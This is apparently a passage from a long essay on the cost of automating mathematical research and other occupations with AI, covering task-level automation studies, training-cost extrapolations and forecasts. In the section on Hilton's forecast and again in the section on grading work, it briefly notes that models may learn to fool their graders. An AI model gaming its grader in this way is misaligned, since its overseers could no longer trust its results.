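All the results in the table answer questions that people had already asked, some of them more than a century ago. Choosing a question well is harder to observe. In one of the clearer examples, from October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg and four colleagues used AlphaEvolve to study ways of reordering a set of items. Quanta reports that they were looking for large values of a certain quantity, and AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines. Ellenberg noticed that the program became much shorter when the number of items was a power of two. When the group worked out why, they discovered high-dimensional cubes that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. AlphaEvolve had found the structure, but the mathematicians recognised that it was interesting and made it the subject of their paper.

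Theory-building often starts from a result like this. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who co-wrote a companion paper to the unit-distance disproof, gave "a moderated yes" when he considered whether it had taught anyone something new about the problem. It had shown that deep number theory is more useful in this kind of geometry than specialists suspected. By August OpenAI had listed five later papers that it said the disproof had inspired, including one that disproved another well-known conjecture. The AI found the connection between the two fields, but much of the credit for turning it into a line of research goes to the people who explained it and looked for other uses.

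Refereeing has become harder. In an interview with Epoch AI before the 2026 results, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said he had counted 12 or 13 new algebraic geometry papers in two months that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. All but one were nonsense, most likely written by AI. He used to recognise such a paper in about ten seconds, but by then he had to read into the middle of it because the introductions had become reasonable. Lean can eliminate most of this work when a paper comes with a formal proof, but a referee also has to judge whether the result is new and important enough to publish.

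None of the 2026 results covers teaching or supervising, which make up much of a university mathematician's job. If a professor spends 40% of her time on research and half of that on finding proofs, her university would still need 80% of her hours even if AI found all the proofs for free. These percentages are invented, but O*NET's task list for postsecondary mathematics teachers is mostly teaching and administration, which also suggests that most of the job is work other than finding proofs.

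Working on proofs also trains mathematicians. Yuen spent a couple of years in graduate school working on quantum games and says he would not trade the experience for anything, because it taught him that he could solve hard problems. If a model can solve a typical thesis problem for a few hundred dollars, supervisors will have to find another way for students to learn this, or assign problems mainly for the experience of solving them.

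### Whether the rest will follow

Some observers think proof was the hard part and that AI will soon take over the rest. Litt's own interview contains one of the better arguments for this. At the time, he thought the models could solve problems at about competition level and had raised mathematicians' productivity by perhaps a percent or two. But he saw nothing special about mathematics, and thought the main obstacle was that models could not do tasks that take a person six months. He expected that models able to do such tasks in software might do good mathematical research too. In February, after AI systems had solved more than half of the First Proof questions, he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

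Past predictions also support this view. As recently as July, the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. People who are confident that AI can't choose good questions may be making the same mistake. Choosing well may also matter less when attempts are cheap. At $200 per problem, a developer could try all 4,000 of October's problems for $800,000 and let people look through the results. Explanations could also improve quickly, because readers can tell a model which ones helped them. Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects powerful mathematics to contain parts that people can understand, however long the full proof is.

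The opposing view is that the rest of the job is a different kind of work. Lean can check a model's proofs during training, but no program can check whether a question deserves ten years of effort. Trying every problem on a list also depends on having one, and mathematicians wrote the lists that OpenAI used. Even a perfect explanation needs a reader with enough training to follow it. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist like Tao, worries that mathematicians will lose their direct experience of understanding, which better models would not restore.

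Tao expects what he calls "big mathematics", large collaborations in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Alpöge's account doesn't fit that division very well, since he credits Claude with some of the most surprising ideas in the proof. In early 2026, Quanta's reporter found nobody who thought AI would replace mathematicians, but those interviews came before all the results in the table.

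The evidence that AI can do a mathematician's job is stronger for some parts than for others. AI already writes proofs and formalises them, and it will probably come to explain them too, since explaining is a writing task that experts can grade. There are too few examples to tell whether AI can choose questions and build theory, and the human contribution to those examples is too hard to separate from the AI's. Whether AI takes over teaching and supervising depends partly on what students and universities want from a person. No one has published the cost of automating any of these tasks, so the cost of automating the whole job can't be estimated by multiplying the price of a proof.

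Litt's main worry has shifted from what the models can do to what happens to the profession. After August's results he described a nightmare scenario, which he did not call likely, in which university mathematicians play "the slot machine for theorems" and fail to train a next generation. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. If many of them leave, universities will have fewer people to teach, referee and explain the proofs, whether or not AI can do that work by then.

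## Experiments that price automation one work task at a time

Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have estimated the cost of automating work one task at a time. For each task, they compare the cost of an AI system that could do it well enough with the wages the system would save. So far they have done this for computer vision, in which a model sorts or labels images, because engineers have better records of what such systems cost. Few of a mathematician's tasks involve sorting images, but the studies also measure how fast costs rise with accuracy and how much depends on the number of employers sharing a system, which both matter for any occupation.

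### The bakery example

Earlier studies mostly rated tasks for "AI exposure", meaning that AI might be able to do them, without examining whether anyone would pay to automate them. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking ingredients by eye is about 6% of their duties. A camera system that took over the checking would save the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages.

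Svanberg and colleagues estimate that the engineering for such a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, that comes to about $2.9 million. Even counting benefits as well as wages, a firm would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering cost, before paying for any data or computing.

They repeated this comparison for 414 vision tasks. For each one, they asked people who knew the job how accurate a worker had to be to count as qualified. The answers averaged 92%. They then estimated how many labelled images it would take to fine-tune an existing model to that level, and added the costs of data, computing and engineers.

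The data requirement rises steeply with accuracy. In their formula, which comes from earlier experiments, the error rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.12, so halving the error takes about 320 times as many images. If 1,000 images were enough for 90% accuracy, 95% would take about 320,000 and 97.5% about 100 million. The upper end of this curve is uncertain because the experiments behind it never exceeded 95% accuracy. About 40% of the vision tasks require more than that.

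### Why so few tasks were worth automating

About 36% of American jobs outside farming included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that, or about 0.4% of the total.

The 23% is a share only of the pay for vision tasks. The study did not estimate the cost of replacing anyone's whole job, or of using a language model. News reports made the finding sound broader. For example, Rai (2024), in *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*, wrote that AI could effectively replace only 23% of workers, measured by wages.

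Changing any one cost assumption raised the share worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. Assuming that an AI system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced raised it to 30%. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and two part-time engineers, in which a system cost $165,000 to build and about $123,000 a year to maintain. Even then, only 49% was worth automating. Many firms spend so little on any single vision task that some would not recover the cost of a $1,000 system.

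Sharing a system made a much bigger difference. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, but the share would rise to 88% if one system did each task for the entire country.

The engineering cost behind these results comes from a single six-month IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve computer vision. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each account for $1.44 million of the $1,765,000. Svanberg and colleagues tested costs from a fifth of this level to twice as high, so the result does not depend on the exact number, though it does depend on each firm having to pay for a project of roughly this kind.

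### From accuracy to hours saved

The 2024 study assumed that a firm would either automate a task completely or not at all. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues let firms choose how accurate a system to build and keep people for whatever it could not do. This required one formula for the cost of a given level of accuracy and another for the labour it saves.

For the first, they fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings. They varied the number of categories from 2 to 500, the number of images per category from 13 to 1,300, and the size of the model from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. The formula they fitted to the 4,000 resulting observations was

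> loss = e^k × (α ÷ D^a + β ÷ T^b + σ ÷ M^c + G)

Loss is a penalty that grows when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. D is the number of training images, T the number of training steps and M the number of parameters. The other letters are constants, and all of them except G depend on the number of categories.

Each of the three fractions shrinks more and more slowly as its input grows. For a task with ten categories, halving the training-step fraction takes about five times as many steps, halving the model-size fraction takes nearly four times as many parameters, and halving the data fraction takes more than a hundred times as many images. Increasing only one input eventually helps little because the other two fractions remain.

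The formula predicted results well on data held back from the fitting, but it is less reliable near perfect performance. The fitted value of G is −0.30, so with large enough inputs the formula predicts a negative loss, which is impossible. Li and colleagues present it as a description of the range they tested, not as a universal law.

To turn loss into labour, they used entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a worker has to resolve. Suppose an animal could belong to any of eight equally likely species. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it. If a model narrows the eight down to two, one question remains, and the model has done two thirds of the work. The general formula, which also allows for the errors people normally make, is

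> share of labour saved = (H_task − H_AI) ÷ (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the initial uncertainty, H_AI is the model's loss, and H_required is the loss that corresponds to a typical worker's accuracy. The share has a maximum of 1, where the system needs no human help with the visual part of the task.

Psychologists found in the 1950s that the time people take to choose rises roughly linearly with entropy. This finding is reasonable support for applying the formula to quick decisions, but weaker support for applying it to paid hours. A radiologist with a shortlist of two diagnoses may still have to examine the whole scan. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. The formula may therefore overstate what a partly accurate system saves.

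### A worked example

The table compares two systems for a task with 100 categories. The shares of labour saved are Li and colleagues' own figures, measured against a requirement of no errors. The costs are the inputs multiplied by the paper's default prices, which cover five years of upkeep. They exclude running costs, which are small.

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
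| Training steps | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5 million |
| Labour saved | 69.5% | 89.4% |
| Engineering | $3.49 million | $3.49 million |
| Data | $0.15 million | $0.62 million |
| Training compute | $0.19 million | $19.15 million |
| Total cost | $3.8 million | $23.3 million |

Suppose a firm expects to pay workers $20 million for this task over the five years. The smaller system would save $13.9 million in wages, for a net gain of about $10 million. The larger one would save $17.9 million but cost $23.3 million. Automating the extra 20 percentage points of the work would save $4 million in wages and cost more than $19 million, so the firm should buy the smaller system and keep people for the remaining 30%.

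An industry that pays $500 million in wages for the same task should choose the larger system, because 20 percentage points are then worth about $100 million. With these two options, the larger system is the better choice when the wage bill is above about $98 million. If the wage bill is below about $5.5 million, neither system is worth building.

Almost all of the extra cost in this example is for computing, and that price looks far too high. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, training the larger system would cost about $2,800 instead of $19 million, including the thousand trial rounds of fine-tuning that Li and colleagues allow for. Their price for training compute doesn't follow from the inputs they list. One of those inputs is a chip's speed per hour, but Svanberg and colleagues give the same number per second.

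At the H100 price, the larger system costs $4.1 million in total and the smaller one $3.6 million. The firm with the $20 million wage bill should now choose the larger system, for a net gain of nearly $14 million. Engineering costs still keep small employers from automating, but computing costs no longer give a firm much reason to stop at 70%. If the paper's simulations also used the high price, they probably overstate how often firms would choose partial automation.

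The diminishing returns don't depend on prices. For a task with 500 categories, the smaller system saves 35% of the labour, and 1% more of all three inputs raises that saving by 0.85%. The larger system saves 75%, and the same increase in inputs raises its saving by only 0.16%. On two-category tasks, the increase is 0.10% for the smaller system and 0.04% for the larger one.

Very hard tasks behave differently at first. With 1,000 categories, the smaller system saves only 8% of the labour, but 1% more of every input raises that saving by more than 5%. A firm that ran only a small pilot on such a task could easily give up just before the returns improved.

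### One firm or the whole economy

Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. The 3,778 "domain experts" they surveyed were online respondents who said they were familiar with the occupation. GPT-4o estimated how many categories each task involved and how much of it was visual, and five researchers checked its estimates.

When each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small. If firms in the same narrow industry share systems, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. With one system per task for the whole economy, it rises to 99.6%, including 95.8% through full automation.

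The 10.8% is less than half of the earlier study's 23%, even though firms in the newer model can also automate a task partially. Systems in the newer model are more expensive because they have to match a typical worker rather than the worst acceptable one, developers retrain them six times a year instead of once, and eight people label each image. These differences probably explain most of the gap.

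Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for firms that build their own systems, but when the whole economy shares a system, partial automation accounts for only 3.8% of the pay. How long people keep part of the work therefore depends mostly on whether suppliers can sell the same system to many employers.

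Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers could do this quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, even though O*NET groups the two together. Firms may also refuse to share the images a supplier needs, and winning over thousands of customers takes a large sales effort. In their simulations, shared systems led to significant automation within a decade if the number of workers each system served grew by 20% a year, but reaching the full potential took decades if it grew by 5%.

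Even shared systems don't automate whole occupations. At the industry level, airport security screeners have the largest share of working time worth automating, about 24%. They spend about that much of their time on simple visual checks, and systems could take over nearly all of it. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on two visual tasks, but these involve about 250 species or more. Only 5.9% of their time is worth automating, and only through partial automation. Across the economy, vision systems could replace work that accounts for less than 4% of total pay.

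At $3.5 million in engineering costs per task, building a separate system for each of the 18.5 tasks in an average occupation would cost about $65 million. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading general model, but it assumes that a custom system could do every task. Most tasks can't be reduced to sorting things into a fixed list of categories, so another $3.5 million system would not automate them.

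### How much applies to language models

Svanberg and colleagues expected the same economics to apply to language models, with some differences. They noted that language skills carry over between settings better than vision skills, and that firms already store large amounts of text, but they still expected firms to pay for fine-tuning on specialised knowledge. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted a system to identify its parts from customers' photographs, and the researchers doubted that any general model would have been trained on enough examples of those parts.

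They left open how many language tasks would need no fine-tuning. For those tasks, the economy-wide results are a better guide than the firm-level ones, because customers of a general model already share most of its development cost. A firm that has to connect the model to its own records and software still bears part of the fixed cost.

Prices have also fallen much faster than was assumed in the vision studies. Svanberg and colleagues expected computing to become 22% cheaper each year, but Epoch AI found that the cost of running language models fell at least ninefold a year. In one simulation by Svanberg and colleagues, the entire cost of a vision system halved every year, and automating half of vision work became worthwhile in 2026. However, they warned that the slowest-falling cost would set the overall pace, and engineers' pay has not fallen like that.

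The last gains in accuracy still cost the most, but the amounts are now tiny. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kinds of tasks people do for pay in online experiments. One small model got 78% right at an average cost of $0.03 per task, while the two best models got 82.5% right for just under $0.25. The last 4.5 percentage points cost about seven times as much as the first 78. The better models are worth the extra cost if each additional correct answer saves more than about $4.90, which is less than many professionals earn in five minutes. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

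For many employers, people's time is now a bigger expense than the model. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the choice in a simple form. AI is cheaper when

> compute cost + wage × review time < wage × time to do the task by hand

If a worker earning $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to check and correct an AI's work on a task that would otherwise take an hour, the employer saves money as long as the compute costs less than $45. If checking and correcting takes 55 minutes, the limit is $5. The savings also have to cover any one-off cost of connecting the AI to the firm's systems.

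*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) applies a more detailed version of this reasoning to centres that monitor computer networks for attacks. The centres use ready-trained language models, so they pay nothing for the original training, but most ways of using the models still lost money. Only accurate models bought as an online service, with low set-up costs and predictable performance, were profitable. Centres that ran models on their own chips spent more on the chips than they saved in labour.

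In simulations of one kind of workplace, the price of the model mattered less than whether it could work unsupervised. With the most accurate models and predictable performance, a centre could afford to spend about 10% of its normal operating costs on setting up the system. This rose to 20% if redoing the model's mistakes cost nothing, and to between 80% and 90% if the model worked without supervision. However, a model has to be accurate before anyone can sensibly leave it unsupervised.

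Firms also have costs and restrictions that better models don't remove. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate workers using a chatbot, and estimated that the chatbot could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Apart from physical work and other basic limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' own software. Studies across many occupations, including *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), usually measure whether a model succeeds, but not how much it costs to get an acceptable result.

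The vision studies' formula for labour saved doesn't apply to mathematics, because there is no fixed list of possible proofs to narrow down. The high cost of accuracy also matters less, because a developer can pay for more attempts instead of a nearly perfect model and use Lean, a proof checker, to reject the failures. An employer whose work has no such checker has to pay for high accuracy or for someone to find the mistakes.

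## Extending the estimate from mathematics to other occupations

The compute and data needed to automate mathematics are a useful guide to other occupations only if mathematics is not too unusual, and people close to the field disagree about that. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some AI companies chose mathematics as "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". On this view, other professions will follow soon. Others think AI advanced so fast in mathematics because it has features that most work lacks.

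### A forecast that mathematics would come first

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), the AI alignment researcher Jacob Hilton thought it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse than them at most office jobs. He defined a "vastly superhuman" system as one that could prove or disprove a statement within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found the proof in about ten years. He thought such a system could arrive in four to eight years, and doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

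He expected mathematics to move quickly because checking is cheap. In board games and video games, where a program can score every attempt, researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that beats people. But a model can't go far beyond human ability by practising on a fixed set of problems that people have already solved. Hilton thought two more ingredients, with enough scale, would be sufficient:

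1. Automatic problem generation. The problems have to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and their difficulty has to rise in small enough steps for the model to keep learning.
2. Reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into formal proof. Without some formal checking, he thought, a model would learn to fool its grader. Without ordinary language, the problems would miss what mathematicians find interesting.

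He argued that automation of other work would lag in proportion to how hard the work is to check. For example, AI was still unimpressive at managing a small business. Practice on easily checked tasks would help somewhat, but developers might eventually have to collect slow and expensive feedback from the real world. He expected the infrastructure for this to take several years to build, so he considered a lag of two to five years or more plausible. He also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world output in 2025. Even if it grew tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1% by 2033.

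One commenter doubted that proofs needed to be translated into formal ones. Mathematicians mostly check each other's proofs in ordinary language, and the commenter suspected that the gold-medal models of 2025 had learned from AI graders that did the same. If AI can learn to check written arguments reliably, it may also learn to check software and other work that is fairly easy to judge, which would narrow the gap between mathematics and other occupations. Another commenter agreed about the 2025 models but thought that their training had probably still relied in part on known answers, which don't exist for problems beyond human ability.

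Hilton had also set aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and a commenter thought his forecast might depend heavily on this exclusion. Fully automating research engineering could make AI progress about three times faster, which would shorten a lag of several years.

Events in 2026 have supported Hilton's forecast for mathematics, though progress has been faster than he expected. About a year after the forecast, he wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than two years before his four-to-eight-year window began. It is harder to tell whether any system meets his definition. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems in October, but nobody knows how many of the others a mathematician could have settled in ten years. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July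 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to pass professional mathematicians "very shortly", according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

The evidence on his two ingredients is mixed. Models can now translate long proofs into Lean, but DeepSeek reached gold-medal level with a model that graded proofs in ordinary language, as the commenter had thought possible. The leading laboratories have not said which method they rely on, or how many practice problems their models write for themselves.

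It is too early to judge the other half of the forecast. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Had those occupations grown at the overall rate, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. But these counts predate the mathematical results of 2026, and employment also falls for other reasons. The number of American mathematicians fell from 2,930 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* to 2,030 twenty years later, although AI could not prove research theorems for nearly all of that time.

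### Rating occupations for reinforcement learning

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) compares jobs more systematically. It rates 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 894 occupations by how feasible it would be to build an RL environment that could teach a model to do each task.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the tasks. It saw the occupation's title and the task description, and first decided whether the task requires a physical body. Tasks that it judged to require one, 40.7% of the total, scored zero. The model then rated each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight qualities, writing a short justification before each number.

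| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The work produces something concrete that a grader can inspect | 6.4 |
| A program can operate the necessary tools | 6.1 |
| The relevant information is available in digital form | 5.5 |
| Software can simulate the setting cheaply and faithfully | 5.4 |
| Feedback is frequent and specific | 4.6 |
| A grader can verify the result objectively | 4.5 |
| The work needs few decisions in sequence | 4.4 |
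| One instance of the task is much like the next | 3.7 |

A task's score is the average of its eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

> score = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 71, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at about 69. Dishwashers, stonemasons and floor layers score zero. Among broad groups, office and administrative support averages 49, computer and mathematical occupations 47, and construction 8. Scores peak at about 37 in the middle of the career ladder and are lowest for executives, at about 27.

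Earlier indices mostly measured what AI could already do, and Epoch AI found little agreement between them. In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and estimated that about half of American employment was at high risk of automation. Arntz and colleagues rated individual tasks instead and estimated the share at only 9% across the richer countries of the OECD.

The most widely cited recent index, by Eloundou and colleagues, rates whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Its correlation with the RL scores is 0.88 across all occupations, but only 0.15 once Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave out physical tasks. The two indices give similar results for which jobs AI can't reach, but differ widely on the rest. Gas plant operators and railroad conductors score much higher on the RL index than on Eloundou's, because their work involves little text but has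 clear outcomes that instruments measure immediately. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists score lower on the RL index. A language model can help them write, but their work is hard to simulate or grade objectively.

The scores have had little testing. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say in their abstract that they validated the rubric against confirmed cases of deployment, but they don't describe those cases in the paper, and they list comparison with expert ratings and actual adoption as a next step. They also compared the scores with job advertisements and found that, after ChatGPT's release, occupations scoring one standard deviation higher had 2.9% fewer openings than would otherwise be expected. The result is only marginally significant (p = 0.085), and most of the decline seems to have begun in late 2024 or after.

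The equal weighting is a more basic problem. A task that gets 10 for seven of the qualities and 1 for simulation scores 87.5, even though the paper describes RL as impractical without a simulated setting. Research proofs in mathematics vary enormously and require long chains of decisions, so they would probably rate badly on the two qualities with the lowest averages, though they would rate very well on verification. The progress of 2026 suggests that easy verification can make up for low ratings on the other two, which fits Hilton's ranking better than it fits an equal average.

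The index also measures feasibility, not the amount of training required, so a task that scores 70 doesn't necessarily need half as many training tasks as one that scores 35. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink add that wages, costs and legal limits will affect what employers automate, and that some of the highest-scoring occupations are poorly paid.

### A worked extrapolation

No one has measured how many training tasks it takes to teach a model an average work task. We assume 1,000 here to show how an estimate for the whole economy would work. The costs below, $1,000 to make a training task and $2,400 for the compute to practise on it, come from the market prices and the Mechanize calculation discussed earlier. The count of work tasks is from O\*NET release 30.3.

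> 18,796 work tasks × 1,000 training tasks × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $64 billion

This comes to about $63 million for each of the 1,016 occupations. An average occupation would have 18,500 training tasks, somewhat fewer than the 24,667 coding tasks DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model. But AlphaProof trained on 80 million translated statements for essentially one kind of work. The assumed 1,000 training tasks could therefore be far too few for some of an occupation's tasks, while for others the general model may need no extra practice.

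The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Total | Per occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $64 billion | $63 million |
| 100 training tasks per work task | $6.4 billion | $6.3 million |
| 10,000 training tasks per work task | $639 billion | $629 million |
| Training once for each of O\*NET's 2,087 shared activities | $7.1 billion | $7 million |
| Replacing a quarter of the training tasks in each of the next four years | $128 billion | $126 million |

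Under the combined favourable assumptions, with 100 training tasks for each shared activity, the total falls to $0.7 billion. With 10,000 training tasks per activity, no sharing and the same rate of replacement, it is about $1.3 trillion. The highest total is 1,800 times the lowest, although both use the same prices for training tasks and compute.

Whether $63 million is a lot depends on the occupation. The next table combines headcounts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026) with pay from its *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*, and adds mathematicians for comparison.

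| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Annual wage bill | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 | $262 million | $31,000 |
| Customer service representatives | 2.6 million | $46,590 | $121 billion | $24 |
| General and operations managers | 3.5 million | $134,940 | $473 billion | $18 |

A developer can afford to be very inefficient when training a model for a large occupation. The training would cost almost three months' pay per mathematician, but only about one hour's pay per customer service representative. Even at 10,000 training tasks per work task, it would cost only $242 per representative, about a day and a half's pay, compared with $310,000 per mathematician.

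American employees earn about $10.8 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the $64 billion estimate for the whole economy is also small, at about 0.6% of one year's pay. These estimates are suspiciously cheap. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so if $63 million were enough to automate customer service, some developer would surely have spent it. Employers did cut customer service jobs by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, but 2.6 million jobs remained.

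Part of the explanation is that the example leaves out the cost of running the model, checking its work and fitting it into each employer's systems. The rest probably comes from the four assumptions behind any extrapolation: that the task list is complete, that someone can grade the work, that training on one task transfers to others, and that the next task will cost about as much to automate as the last.

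### Whether the task list is complete

O\*NET describes each duty in a sentence, which leaves out most of what an experienced worker knows. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't write it down. A sales manager may know when a customer is bluffing but be unable to explain how they know. The RL rubric allows a low rating where important information is tacit, but the rating model is given only the job title and the one-sentence description, so it probably misses many of these cases. A developer would discover them when a model that had passed all its training tasks failed in an actual job.

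The extrapolation includes physical work, but the price it gives for that work is meaningless. Each work task costs $3.4 million in the original example, whether it is processing a payroll or laying a floor. Leaving out the 40.7% of tasks that are physical would reduce the total to about $38 billion, but the AI would then be unable to do them. Training a robot takes machines and physical practice, real or simulated. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left robotics out of their index, and the prices of software environments are a poor guide to the cost of training robots.

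This limits the advantage of large occupations. Of the ten largest in the United States, only general managers, customer service representatives and office clerks could do most of their work through a computer. The other seven employ about 24 million people and include home health aides, nurses, cashiers and warehouse stockers. The $63 million would come to less than $19 for each of the 3.4 million registered nurses, but a model trained in software can't move a patient or change a dressing.

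The list also gets out of date. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that one recent release updated task ratings for 78 occupations. At one such update a year, covering all 1,016 occupations would take 13 years. New technology also adds duties. In release 29.3, O\*NET identified emerging tasks involving drones in 55 occupations.

Epoch AI explains that when a machine takes over one task, employers rearrange the work around it, and the tasks that still need people become more important. In a memo quoted in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that AI agents at the company would "primarily do the work" while staff direct, review and help improve them. Few of O\*NET's statements describe supervising an AI agent, so a model trained on those statements would have had little practice at the new job.

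Cheap automation can also create demand for work that nobody did before. One reply to Hilton describes a hypothetical industry in which each prototype takes six months and costs $50,000. If engineers could instead settle design questions by stating them as mathematical problems, they might examine dozens of designs a day for $1,000. Somebody would then have to choose the questions and decide what to build.

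Training AI has become an occupation. LinkedIn counts data annotators among the 25 fastest-growing jobs in the United States in 2026, according to Token Runner. These jobs may not last. In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, most of them generalists, but said it would hire more specialists. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to replace far more people than these jobs employ.

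### Whether someone can grade the work

Verification ratings on the RL rubric run from 1 (even rare experts disagree and there is nothing to inspect) to 10 (a program can check the result with certainty). The average for tasks that don't need a body is 4.5, and a quarter of them get 3 or less. Most office work therefore falls somewhere between a Lean proof and psychotherapy, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give as an example of contested judgement.

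The rubric gives credit for grading such work against written criteria, and for any improvement in this method that seems achievable within five years, so the scores are partly a forecast. If AI graders turn out to be easy to fool, many of the verification ratings will be too high.

People have also been poor at guessing which work would resist automation longest. A 2022 survey asked AI researchers which occupations AI would be able to do last, and the median forecast for the last occupation was about 80 years away. Epoch AI sorts their suggestions into jobs that need personal contact, such as nursing and therapy, jobs that depend on status and charisma, such as politics, and jobs that require originality and rigorous analysis, such as philosophy and AI research. Mathematics also requires originality and rigour, but these protected it from automation much less than the researchers expected.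 Philosophers may be safer, but the reason would be that nobody has a proof checker for philosophy, not that it takes more intelligence.

Another advantage of mathematics, which one commenter on Hilton's post considered important, is that a failed proof does no harm. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts can be very productive when Lean rejects the other nine, but it would be useless in a call centre if all ten attempts reached customers. The training cost per task doesn't account for the extra reliability or human checking that such a job needs.

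### Whether training transfers

Perfect sharing within O\*NET's activities cuts the extrapolated cost from $64 billion to $7.1 billion, but there is little evidence on how much sharing actually happens.

Programming is the occupation most closely linked to mathematics. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a statement in certain kinds of logic is equivalent to a description of what a program should produce, and a proof of the statement is equivalent to a program that produces it. One commenter on Hilton's post argued from this that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The argument is convincing for programs with an exact specification, but customers rarely provide one, and a large part of a software developer's job is finding out what they want.

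Hilton had the impression that progress in programming came mainly from tasks that are easy to check, with some transfer to those that are not. He thought mathematical training might also improve general reasoning, but he expected the benefit to shrink in specialist areas, where success depends more on finely tuned intuitions about one subject. Specialised mathematical ability doesn't seem to transfer far in people, and he thought transfer was generally worse in machine learning.

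None of this has been measured, and Hilton said that he had not looked at comparisons of models trained with and without mathematics. The useful experiment for extrapolation would be to train a model on bookkeeping and then count how many fewer training tasks it needs to learn to handle insurance claims than a model without that training. Economists can include such spillovers in formal models, but without this kind of experiment they have to guess the size.

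We can't answer the question from the RL feasibility scores either. One underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in the eight ratings, so a task that is favourable for RL in one respect tends to be favourable in the others. But two tasks can both be easy to teach without either one helping a model learn the other. Some of the correlation may also come from the rating method, because when a model gives all eight ratings in one reply, its overall assessment of the task may influence each of them.

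The order in which developers train for occupations also affects what each one costs. Suppose training for earlier occupations has already taught the models half of what each later one requires. The first occupation then costs $63 million and each later one about $31 million, so the first looks unusually expensive if it is charged the full cost of skills that later ones reuse. This applies to mathematics if proofs taught the models skills they now use in other occupations. If they didn't, the money spent on proofs did little to reduce the cost of automating those occupations.

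### Whether the next task will cost the same

The estimate of $3,400 per training task assumes that a model can practise in software. For work with slow, real-world consequences, practice could cost far more. Suppose a developer wanted to teach a model to run a small shop, and each attempt lasted a year and put $50,000 of stock and wages at risk. With 64 attempts per training task, as in Mechanize's calculation, one training task would cost $3.2 million, about 940 times the $3,400 estimate. If only 1% of O\*NET's work tasks needed practice like this, 1,000 training tasks for each would cost about $600 billion, more than nine times the total for all work tasks in the original example.

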